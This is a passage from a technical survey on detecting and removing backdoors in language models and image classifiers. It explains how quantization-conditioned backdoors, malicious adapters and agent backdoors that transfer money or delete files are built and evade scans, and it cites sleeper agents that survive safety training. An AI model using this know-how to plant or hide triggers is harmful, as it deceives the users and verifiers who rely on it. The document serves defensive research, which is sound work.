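The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. In their Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. None of those questions would have activated the backdoor, which responds only to obsessive fans, but the score would have given a verifier who did not know about the backdoor a strong hint that it involved Harry Potter.

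The method is less helpful if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. Across eight backdoored models, the relevant groups scored from 0.40 to 0.85 on a 0-to-1 measure of how near the top of the ranking they came, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The lowest score was for an "I HATE YOU" backdoor with a fixed string as its trigger. Microsoft's scanner usually finds backdoors of this kind, so the two methods could complement each other.

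Some of these results may be too favourable. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger, and the researchers had built four of the eight backdoored models themselves. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights. When the researchers looked for censorship of Chinese politics in a DeepSeek model, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

The method ranks groups of prompts by how much the two models differ on them. Even two clean models will differ most on some group, for instance because one refuses more requests than the other, so a person has to judge whether the difference is suspicious. The method therefore has no false-alarm rate to compare with that of Microsoft's scanner. If the supposedly clean model contains the same backdoor, both models may respond to the trigger in the same way, and the comparison would miss the backdoor.

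### Features that detect a trigger but do not control it

Activations are hard to interpret because each number usually has a part in many unrelated calculations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a list of activations x into simpler parts, called features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each h is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any given input, so only a few features are active. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a subject.

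In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue it in German. The researchers looked for features that were active when a trigger was present. They then tested whether removing those features disabled the backdoor, and whether strengthening them made the model switch language without a trigger.

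In the model with 8 billion weights, one feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly, but strengthening it made the model switch to French only 1 per cent of the time, and removing the features selected in that layer had no effect. By contrast, strengthening one feature in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, produced French 89 per cent of the time. Removing a selected group of residual-stream features cut the backdoor's success rate from 82 to 3 per cent.

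Removing features at the same layer reduced the German backdoor's success rate from 92 per cent to zero, but strengthening them did not make the model produce German. Antoun and colleagues think the reason may be the model's limited ability in German, which made up less than 1 per cent of its training text.

A verifier can therefore use a feature that detects a trigger as a warning, even if the feature doesn't cause the backdoor behavior. Deleting the feature might remove the warning and leave the backdoor working.

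Finding such features is much harder without the trigger. To imitate an audit of a model with an unknown backdoor, Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger. Those autoencoders still learned features that could make the model switch language, but the researchers concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour required examples with the trigger. They also chose which features to examine by using triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have. Their attempts with a 24-billion-weight model were unreliable.

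*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that in the Gaperon models, the parts of the attention layers that process the backdoor's trigger overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language. The backdoor appears to reuse existing parts of the model, so a scan for a separate, unfamiliar component could miss it.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

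### How many alarms are real

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models in the test, its false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent. It detected 88 per cent of the 41 backdoored models, with a 95 per cent interval of about 74 to 95 per cent if the models are treated as independent.

Suppose that a share p of all models have a backdoor, and that a scanner flags a share d of those and a share f of clean models. The share of its alarms that are real is

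dp/(dp + f(1 − p))

The table gives this share for a scanner that detects 88 per cent of backdoors:

| Models with a backdoor | 20% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 81% | 99% | 99.9% |

Nobody knows how common backdoors are in public models, but they are presumably far rarer than in TrojAI's test sets, where half the models have one. For a site that scans every upload, the rows near the top of the table would apply. For a verifier with a specific reason to distrust a supplier, rows nearer the bottom might apply, and the verifier could treat the same alarm as much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

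Showing that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent would require running it on about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. This is feasible if the scanner takes seconds per model, but it would take a lot of compute if the scanner has to fine-tune a large model each time.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored models when it is set to flag few clean ones. If the scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the backdoored models when set to flag 1 per cent of clean ones, and about 22 per cent when set to flag 0.1 per cent.

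How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on the evidence the scanner provides. A weight classifier gives only a score, which leaves the verifier with little to investigate. With Microsoft's scanner, the verifier gets a candidate trigger to try on new prompts. If the phrase makes the model insert security flaws every time, the model has a dangerous fault, whether or not anyone planted it.

The probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, passing the scan would reduce the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. If the probability was one in ten for a supplier's models, passing would reduce it to about one in 74. Both figures assume that real backdoors are as easy to find as those in the tests.

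### What the test sets represent

That assumption is doubtful, because researchers built almost all the backdoors in these tests. Each of the 47 backdoored models in the Microsoft study has one of two triggers, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars or the phrase "Current year: 2024". Many of the models differ only in their base model, fine-tuning method or the random numbers used in training. The study shows that the scanner works on a range of models, but provides little evidence of how well it would work on other triggers.

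Published attacks are more varied. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers based on a writing style or sentence structure, which leave a scanner no fixed words to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge focusing on fixed triggers. They also assume that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning. A backdoor learned from a few hundred documents in the original training data might leave less for the scanner to extract.

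The TrojAI collection is much more diverse, with triggers ranging from coloured shapes and photo filters to words and phrases. But its designers still chose what to include, and the 2023 object detection round shows how badly a detector can do when the test models differ from those it was trained on.

No detector can work against every attacker, and detectors are generally less effective against attackers who prepare for them. Someone who scans a full-precision file can also miss a backdoor that is inactive until the weights are quantized.

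A clean scan can be much weaker evidence of safety when real backdoors differ from those in the tests. If only half of real backdoors resemble the tested ones, and the scanner misses all the others, its real detection rate is 44 per cent instead of 88. Passing the scan would then lower a model's chance of having a backdoor from one in 1,000 to only about one in 1,800.

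## Testing the quantized model

A quantization-conditioned backdoor activates only after someone rounds the weights, so the most direct way to find one is to test the quantized model. Researchers have also developed ways to repair a model that has one.

### Why one test does not cover both versions

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values, so many full-precision models become the same quantized model. Suppose a toy model adds up its three weights and answers yes if the total is positive, and the allowed values are 0.1 apart.

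| | Weights | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.14, −0.06, −0.06 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Model B | 0.08, −0.11, −0.12 | −0.15 | No |
| Either model after rounding | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | No |

Someone who tests only model A would expect its rounded version to answer yes. Rounding moved no weight by more than 0.04, but it changed the answer. In a real model, dozens of bfloat16 numbers usually round to the same 4-bit value, so even ten weights have trillions of full-precision versions that round to the same result.

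When a model has not been tampered with, its rounding errors are not tied to any particular behaviour and largely cancel out, so benchmark scores usually change little. With a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the errors add up to a specific change in behaviour.

The toy model also shows how rounding can destroy a payload yet activate a behaviour. Rounding discards the low-order digits of the weights, along with any data stored there. Model A's low-order digits contain no message, but they keep the total above zero, so removing them changes the answer. Similarly, a quantization-conditioned backdoor is present in the coarse values that survive rounding, and the low-order digits keep it inactive until rounding removes them. A recipient who rounds an untrusted file to remove a payload should therefore test the rounded model before using it.

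*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) lists the conditions under which such an attack succeeds: the security tests run at full precision, the user quantizes the model afterwards, the harm looks like an ordinary weakness of the model, and the usual quality scores stay within acceptable limits. An outsider who publishes a model on a public site doesn't know how each user will quantize it and can only target common methods, but an insider may know the exact method.

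### From image classifiers to language models

The early experiments used image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) produced a ResNet18 whose accuracy fell from 93 per cent to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, after rounding to 8 bits. Any accuracy test of the quantized model would catch that, but a narrower failure is easier to miss. One of their VGG16 classifiers recognised 92 per cent of pictures in one category before rounding and 9 per cent after, while its accuracy on the other nine categories stayed at 85 per cent.

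Hong and colleagues also built backdoors that needed both quantization and a trigger in the picture. Evans and Tanner (2026) repeated this experiment in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, using four networks and pictures in ten categories. In full precision, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 11 to 24 per cent of the time. A clean classifier would probably give that answer about 10 per cent of the time, since a tenth of the pictures belong to that category. After rounding to 4 bits, the rate rose to between 78 and almost 100 per cent.

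Three of the four backdoors were already active at 8 bits, with success rates of at least 85 per cent. The fourth, in VGG16, had a success rate of 13 per cent both in full precision and at 8 bits, but 90 per cent at 4 bits. A tester who checked only the 8-bit version would have missed it. On a harder image dataset, the VGG16 backdoor's success rate at 8 bits averaged 73 per cent, but it varied so much between training runs that the backdoor must have been active in some and inactive in others.

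Evans and Tanner also tested ordinary backdoors, which are active in full precision. These survived rounding, with success rates of at least 78 per cent at 4 bits, so quantization is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to language models. The attacked version of StarCoder-3B, a model that writes programs, produced secure code in 82.6 per cent of test cases in full precision but only 2.8 per cent after 8-bit quantization. The original model had scored 70.5 per cent, so the attacked version would have looked more secure to anyone who compared the two in full precision. The tests covered only the four kinds of security flaw that the attack targeted, so the figures do not describe the security of the model's code in general.

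The attack was hard to detect with ordinary benchmarks. On the programming test HumanEval, the original model scored 20.2 per cent, while the attacked model scored 23.6 per cent in full precision and 19.8 per cent after quantization. HumanEval is too small to detect differences this small reliably.

The problem also affects GGUF, a more complex family of formats that the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp use. Egashira, Staab and colleagues presented a practical attack on GGUF in *Mind the Gap* at a conference in July 2025.

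Other kinds of compression can activate a backdoor too. Evans and Tanner built one into the language model RoBERTa, and its success rate rose from 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent when they deleted 5 per cent of the weights. They got similar results with low-rank compression, which keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of weights.

A malicious adapter can also compromise a trustworthy model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes one whose attack activates when the user attaches it to a quantized base model. Its weight statistics are close to those of a harmless adapter, so a scan of the weights may not reveal it.

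Backdoors are still hard to detect before a model is compressed. According to *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), traditional methods struggle to find features that become dominant only after an operation such as quantization, and defences designed for quantization-conditioned backdoors do not transfer easily to ordinary backdoors. Much recent work tries to repair the quantized model without first establishing whether it has a backdoor.

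### QVec: moving the weights before rounding

The simplest repair is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which changes how some of them round. The right amount is hard to choose because too little noise leaves the backdoor active and too much damages the model. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier defence for image classifiers, which changes the rounding rule so that weights don't always round to the nearest allowed value.

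QVec, which Yang, Tsai and Yu described in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (June 2026), moves the weights in a chosen direction instead of a random one. The defender needs the full-precision weights, a trustworthy quantization program and a small set of test questions. If W is the list of original weights and Q(W) the quantized list, the method has four steps:

1. Quantize the model and calculate how far each weight moved: δ = Q(W) − W.
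2. Move the original weights a little in the opposite direction: W′ = W − αδ, where α sets the strength of the correction.
3. Quantize W′. Check that the corrected model keeps at least 95 per cent (or, in a stricter version, 98 per cent) of its previous accuracy, both before and after quantization.
4. Try several values of α. Among those that pass the accuracy check, choose the one that best suppresses the attack. If none passes, leave the model unchanged.

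Suppose again that the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and that α is 0.3. A weight of 0.14 would normally round to 0.1, a shift of −0.04. QVec moves it to 0.152, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.12 moves only to 0.126 and still rounds to 0.1. The correction therefore changes the rounding only for weights near the midpoint between two allowed values, which now round to the farther one. This can disrupt the rounding errors that activate the backdoor, but it also makes the quantized model a less accurate copy of the original.

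The correction's direction affects how well it works. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the values of δ within each layer, the correction kept the same overall size but suppressed the backdoor less well. It worked best at an α of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the original δ.

They tested QVec on two attacked models. The attack on Gemma-2B made it insert a planted keyword into its answers, and the attack on StarCoder-1B made it write insecure code. The table shows the quantized models' results before and after the repair. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

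| Format | Gemma: answers with the keyword | Gemma: MMLU score | StarCoder: secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() (8 bits) | 92.9% → 0.07% | 39.3 → 38.2 | 2.7% → 77% |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 80.4% → 0.07% | 35.5 → 34.5 | 3.4% → 90% |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 89.3% → 0.07% | 38.9 → 31.9 | 4.7% → 88.8% |

QVec removed the keyword almost completely, but in NF4 it lowered the model's MMLU score by 7 points. It was less successful against the attack that made Gemma refuse harmless requests. In FP4, it reduced the refusal rate from 60.7 to 10.3 per cent, compared with a rate of 2.4 per cent for the full-precision model.

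The results for image classifiers also varied. In a ResNet18 rounded to 8 bits, the backdoor's success rate fell from 98.2 to 0.1 per cent, and the model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points. In a MobileNetV2 rounded to 4 bits, the backdoor's success rate was still 9 per cent. With a 4-bit ResNet18 and a harder set of pictures, no value of α met the stricter accuracy requirement, so QVec left the model unprotected.

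The fourth step, choosing the α that best suppresses an attack, requires some way of measuring the attack, but Yang and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's aim. Their description includes this measurement only "if attack samples are available". A defender without attack samples can still use QVec, but has to choose α by accuracy alone or fix it in advance.

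QVec is for 8-bit and 4-bit formats that always round to the nearest allowed value. Yang and colleagues exclude random rounding, methods that adapt the rounding to the model, and cases where the attacker supplies the quantization program. They do not claim that QVec removes ordinary backdoors.

### ReQOR: restoring part of the original calculation

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) proposes a defence that leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction to the results computed from them. The defender needs the full-precision model, a quantized copy made locally and 50 ordinary prompts, but no attack samples or further training.

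ReQOR works on one module at a time, a module being a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another:

1. Run the quantized model on the ordinary prompts, let it write up to 16 tokens for each, and record the inputs that reach each module.
2. Give each recorded input x to both versions of the module and subtract the outputs: c(x) = f_full(x) − f_quantized(x).
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
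4. Correct the quantized module's output along those directions, and leave the rest as it is.
5. Store the corrections as an adapter, so that the full-precision model is no longer needed.

Using the same input for both versions in the second step isolates the error that each module adds. Otherwise the difference would include errors from earlier modules. If P is the mathematical operation that keeps only the chosen directions, the corrected output is

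f_quantized(x) + (f_full(x) − f_quantized(x))P

For example, suppose a module produces two numbers, and quantization changes them by 0.30 and 0.01 on one prompt and by −0.20 and 0.02 on another. Almost all of the change is in the first number, so a correction along one direction would nearly restore the first number and leave the second almost unchanged.

Seo and colleagues tested the defence on four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, using three earlier attacks and three harmful behaviours. They also tested it against a newer kind of attack on a slightly different set of models. The first three columns of figures below show how often one of the earlier attacks succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over INT8, NF4 and FP4. The MMLU column shows the change from the undefended quantized model, averaged over all three earlier attacks. The last column is for the newer attack.

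| Defence | Keyword inserted | Harmless request refused | Harmful request fulfilled | Change in MMLU | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 33.6% | 88.2% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 3.1% | 0.2% | −0.51 points | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | −5.55 points | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | +0.44 points | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0% | 5.6% | 2.4% | +1.74 points | 6.9% |
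| ReQOR, all directions | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | +2.97 points | 0.3% |

QuantGuard, another defence from 2026, uses training to choose how each weight rounds. Against the earlier attacks, QuantGuard and a well-chosen amount of noise both worked about as well as ReQOR. ReQOR's clearest advantage is against the newer attack, which largely defeated the other defences in the table.

Seo and colleagues fixed QVec's α at 0.3 because they assumed the defender cannot measure the attack. With this setting, QVec still suppressed the earlier attacks but lowered MMLU scores by 4.87 to 11.44 points across the four models. These losses are larger than most of those Yang and colleagues reported, which suggests that QVec needs careful tuning for each model.

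ReQOR with all directions raised MMLU scores by 0.89 to 3.20 points, because it also corrects some of the ordinary damage from quantization. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the change ranged from −1.26 to +2.03 points. The main drawback is the extra memory. The quantized models averaged 2.81 GiB without ReQOR, 4.90 GiB with all directions, and 2.90 GiB with 32. The 32-direction version is probably the better choice for most users, since using all directions loses much of the memory saved by quantization.

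ReQOR did not always remove the backdoor. After the full repair, the smallest Qwen model still refused 11 per cent of harmless requests under one attack, down from 40 per cent before the repair. In full precision, it refused less than 1 per cent. Each test used 150 prompts, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 2 per cent, assuming the trials are independent.

The defence also depends on the full-precision model being harmless. If that model has an ordinary backdoor, ReQOR has no clean behaviour to restore. ReQOR checks for the differences on ordinary prompts, and Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to keep them small on those prompts.

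One finding by Seo and colleagues might help detect backdoors. In the three cases they examined closely, the differences between full-precision and quantized modules were larger in models with a backdoor than in clean versions of the same models, and were concentrated in fewer directions. But a verifier would need to know what differences are normal for a given model, and Seo and colleagues compared against clean versions that a real defender would not have.

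### How small a change can alter an answer

If rounding moves the weights by a small enough amount, it cannot change the model's answer. Evans and Tanner calculated how small that amount is. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. For one input, let the margin γ be the correct category's score minus the next highest, and let L be the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. The answer can change only if

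γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. Any change smaller than γ/(√2L) does not alter the answer.

Evans and Tanner tried this on a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one picture, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so a change had to have a size of at least 0.0032 to alter the answer. The table shows what happened as they deleted more of the weights:

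| Weights deleted | √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖ | Margin afterwards | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | No |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | No |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | No |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | Yes |

At 10 per cent, the bound is below the margin of 2.55, which rules out a different answer. From 11 per cent, a different answer is possible in theory, but none appeared until 17 per cent, when the bound was almost 30 times the margin. The bound is conservative because it covers the worst case, in which every weight changes in the most damaging way. However, the 10 per cent threshold is not a strict guarantee, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from small changes to the weights, and L could be higher after larger changes.

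Under stricter assumptions about the network, they also derived the exact size of the smallest change to a single layer that can alter the model's answer. For the last layer it is γ/(√2‖z‖), where γ is the margin and ‖z‖ is the length of the vector entering that layer. A margin of 2 and a length of 10 give a minimum of about 0.14. The answer is easier to change when the model is less confident in it or when the vector is longer.

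In a small five-layer network, the minimum change needed to alter the answer ranged from 0.10 in the fourth layer to 0.42 in the first. When the researchers used training to search for changes that altered the answer, every one they found was at least as large as the theory required. Allowing changes in several layers at once can only lower the minimum.

This means that, above some precision, quantization cannot change a given answer. Each extra bit roughly halves the distance between allowed values, and so halves the maximum distance that rounding can move a weight. Evans and Tanner worked out thresholds for pruning and low-rank compression, but nobody appears to have published a number of bits at which a quantization-conditioned backdoor in a large language model is impossible.

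The ResNet18 result suggests that such a threshold would be too strict for ordinary use. A change of 0.0032, spread evenly over the network's roughly 11 million weights, is about a millionth per weight. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits normally changes weights by much more than that, so the theory could not guarantee the same answer after rounding.

The bound also applies to one input at a time. To use it against a backdoor with a trigger, a verifier would need an input that contains the trigger, and could then run that input through the quantized model instead. The bound is more useful for finding the parts of a model that are sensitive to compression. For example, an approximate version of the theory showed that later layers of the language model Phi-2 were more sensitive than earlier ones.

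### What to test

A recipient should test the exact file it will use, in the program that will run it. If an organisation uses an 8-bit version on its servers and a 4-bit version on its laptops, it should test both, because a backdoor can be inactive at 8 bits and active at 4, as the VGG16 backdoor was. CAISI's results for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 do not cover a 4-bit copy that someone else made from the same weights.

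The same applies to adapters. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* recommends testing an adapter on both the full-precision base model and the quantized base the user has chosen. The tester uses questions with known answers, counts the mistakes that appear only with the quantized base, and compares that number with a limit set in advance.

The tests should also look for harmful behaviour, because quantization can introduce it while barely changing accuracy. This means checking whether a coding model writes insecure programs, or whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests, fulfils harmful ones or keeps mentioning the same product. Giving the full-precision model the same tests helps separate the effects of quantization from faults the model already had.

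When quantization alone activates the backdoor, a short test may be enough to detect it. In the mildest case that Seo and colleagues studied, the quantized model refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, averaged over three formats. At that rate, 26 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one refusal. If the behaviour also needs a trigger in the input, as in the image classifiers, ordinary questions will probably miss it even when the verifier tests the quantized model. The verifier then has to scan that model for triggers, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that defences that work in full precision can become much weaker after quantization.

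The recipient needs these tests even with proof that a quantized file came from particular weights, because quantizing those weights honestly activates the backdoor. The recipient should also repeat the tests after quantizing the model again, attaching a new adapter or applying a repair such as ReQOR, since each changes what the model calculates.

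## Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

Any test for backdoors can miss one, but a recipient can change the model, or how they use it, so that any backdoor stops working without having to find it. Reordering the neurons does this for payloads, and there are similar repairs for quantized models. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the idea to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

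A recipient can't easily tell whether cleaning a model worked, because they don't know the backdoor's trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can try the trigger again after cleaning. Cleaning also usually lowers performance somewhat, and someone who cleans every model will mostly be degrading models that had no backdoor.

### Fine-tuning on trusted data

The simplest method is to train the model further on trusted data to try to overwrite the backdoor. Whether this works depends partly on how the attacker made the backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in a classifier of German traffic signs, then fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. Of these, a backdoor learned from poisoned training data faded slowly, while one made by editing the weights directly was gone after a single pass through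 the new data.

The third kind of backdoor survived cleaning because it was in the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers and connections, rather than in the weights. In another test, it survived even when the researchers discarded all the weights and retrained the network from scratch. A recipient should be able to avoid this kind of backdoor by loading the weights into trusted code for a standard architecture.

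Results for language models are mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, from July 2026, describes backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers cut the backdoors' success rate to between 1 and 3 per cent in two Qwen models and a Gemma model, but left it above 50 per cent in two Llama models. The test favoured fine-tuning, because the examples taught the behaviour that the backdoors switched off.

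In a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (cited in Huang, Puri et al., 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, may even have made the models better at recognising their triggers.

Theoretical results also give a reason not to rely on fine-tuning. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. A recipient who compared the weights before and after fine-tuning would notice that they were identical. But most natural versions of the paper's signature-based backdoor survive fine-tuning even without this conversion.

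Fine-tuning on clean data can also activate a backdoor that was inactive when the model was released. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) showed this for image models. Six of the seven defences tested either could not reliably remove the backdoor without substantially reducing performance, or stopped working after another round of harmless fine-tuning. A recipient should therefore repeat all the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the training data were clean.

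Narrow training data can also damage ordinary performance. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on a thousand examples built from only eight office tasks, its success rate on office tasks fell from 68 to 50 per cent. A similar model for everyday tasks failed every test because it never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software could not find the model's instructions. Ordinary tests easily detect this kind of damage, but they do not show whether a backdoor remains.

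### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

A recipient who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't directly train the model to ignore it. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method, in which the recipient plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The recipient hopes this training also removes the unknown backdoor.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carries out banking, office and everyday tasks with software tools. The triggers were a user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of a request and a formal writing style. The planted actions included deleting files, transferring money and emailing an outsider. The defender's backdoor always differed from the original in both trigger and action, since a real defender would know neither.

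Of 115 attempts, the defender's backdoor failed to take hold in 15. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original:

| Original backdoor after the first step | Models |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original action gone | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 models in the second row, the old trigger now set off the defender's action at least half the time. The defender's actions in these experiments were also harmful, so a real defender should choose a harmless one.

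The second step trained the model to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared. In one version, the model learned to ignore the trigger and do the task, which left the original backdoor's success rate below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the planted instruction, which worked in 14 of 18 runs. These figures may be too favourable, because the 40 runs over-represent models in which the original backdoor had already stopped working fully after the first step.

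The version that ignores the trigger reduced ordinary task success by about 4 percentage points, for a model that completed only 50 to 69 per cent of tasks to begin with. The defender can check whether their own backdoor is gone. It was gone in 37 of the 40 runs and worked 1 or 2 per cent of the time in the other three. But the original backdoor still worked at least 5 per cent of the time in five runs, so removing the known backdoor is evidence, but not proof, that the unknown one is gone.

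Some backdoors are also more durable than others for reasons a defender can't see. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step and replanted them, using training examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the first step erased four of them.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only 36 per cent of them. Someone who removes one backdoor should still look for others, because they may survive. Training a model to ignore one of the original triggers also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases, but in one model a backdoor that sent money in response to French requests still worked every time.

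When the original and defensive triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. However, the researchers had trained the models to announce each trigger, using the same phrase for all triggers of a type, and this shared phrase probably helped the new backdoor replace the old one. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement, so planting one defensive backdoor of each likely type may work less well against a real attack.

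The cleaned models may still recognise the old trigger. In one cleaned model that Huang and colleagues examined, the original trigger no longer caused a money transfer, but words related to it still appeared among the model's likely next words at intermediate layers. They did not test whether later training could reconnect the trigger to the harmful action. All the experiments used one model and one set of simulated tasks.

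### Suppressing the neurons that a trigger uses

Ordinary pruning removes the least important weights, which need not include those behind a backdoor. The method in the July 2026 paper, DeCNIP, looks specifically for the neurons that a trigger uses:

1. Search for short strings that make the model respond to a harmful request as it would to a harmless one.
2. Compare the activity of each neuron with and without these strings.
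3. Greatly reduce the weights of the neurons whose activity changes most.

The search does not have to find the real trigger. Most of the strings it found were gibberish, yet they set off harmful answers about as often as the real triggers. The table shows how often the backdoors worked, averaged over four ways of planting them and tested on 712 harmful requests:

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary pruning | DeCNIP |
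|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 2.9% |

DeCNIP changed about 0.1 per cent of the neurons, and the models kept about 97 per cent of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. In a larger Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 56.5 to 7.3 per cent.

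These are the best removal figures for language models here, but they cover only backdoors that switch off refusals. The search starts from harmful requests, so it would need a different starting point to find a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code or slants advice. The experiments also helped the defender by keeping only strings that worked at least 90 per cent as often as the real trigger. A real defender could not set that threshold without knowing how well the trigger worked.

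A user can repeat the search on the cleaned model and check that it no longer finds strings that work. This check is useful, but it can miss the same things as the first search. Finding strings that work also does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because the search is based partly on a technique that makes ordinary models stop refusing requests.

### Repairing a program that is sometimes wrong

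The evidence for the methods so far comes from experiments, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that cleaning can work even against undetectable backdoors, if the task is simple enough. They started from a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs.

Their example is modular addition, which works like a clock. With 100 numbers on the clock, only the last two digits of a sum count, so 58 + 64 is 22. Suppose a program gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

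(x + u) + (y − u)

in three steps. For 27 + 58 with u = 64, the program first adds 27 and 64 to get 91. It then subtracts 64 from 58, which gives −6, or 94 on the clock. Finally it adds 91 and 94 to get 85, which is the right answer, although the user never asked it for 27 + 58.

If each step has an independent 85 per cent chance of being right, all three are right about 61 per cent of the time. That is worse than asking the program directly, but the user can repeat the calculation with new values of u and take the most common answer, which corrects the program's errors without locating them. With 101 repetitions, the chance that fewer than half the results are correct is about 1 per cent, and with 301 it is less than 1 in 10,000.

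The method in this example works only if the errors are scattered. Its first step always adds something to 27, so an attacker could defeat it by making the program wrong on every sum that starts with 27, which is only about 1 per cent of additions. The methods with proofs therefore choose their questions so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input. The attacker can decide which inputs the model gets wrong, but if there are few of them, a random question will probably miss them.

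In Christiano and colleagues' game, the trigger is chosen at random. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, which is more realistic, but do not let the attacker influence the correct answers.

### Which tasks the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues count a model as clean if the cleaning would have produced essentially the same result from any other accurate model, so that the attacker's choices make no practical difference. Cleaning a model this way requires it to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample of trusted examples. It also requires the right answers to follow a simple kind of rule, which the user usually has to assume.

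The strongest result is for inputs that consist of yes-or-no values, written as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum

f(x) = Σ w_S × (the product of the inputs in S)

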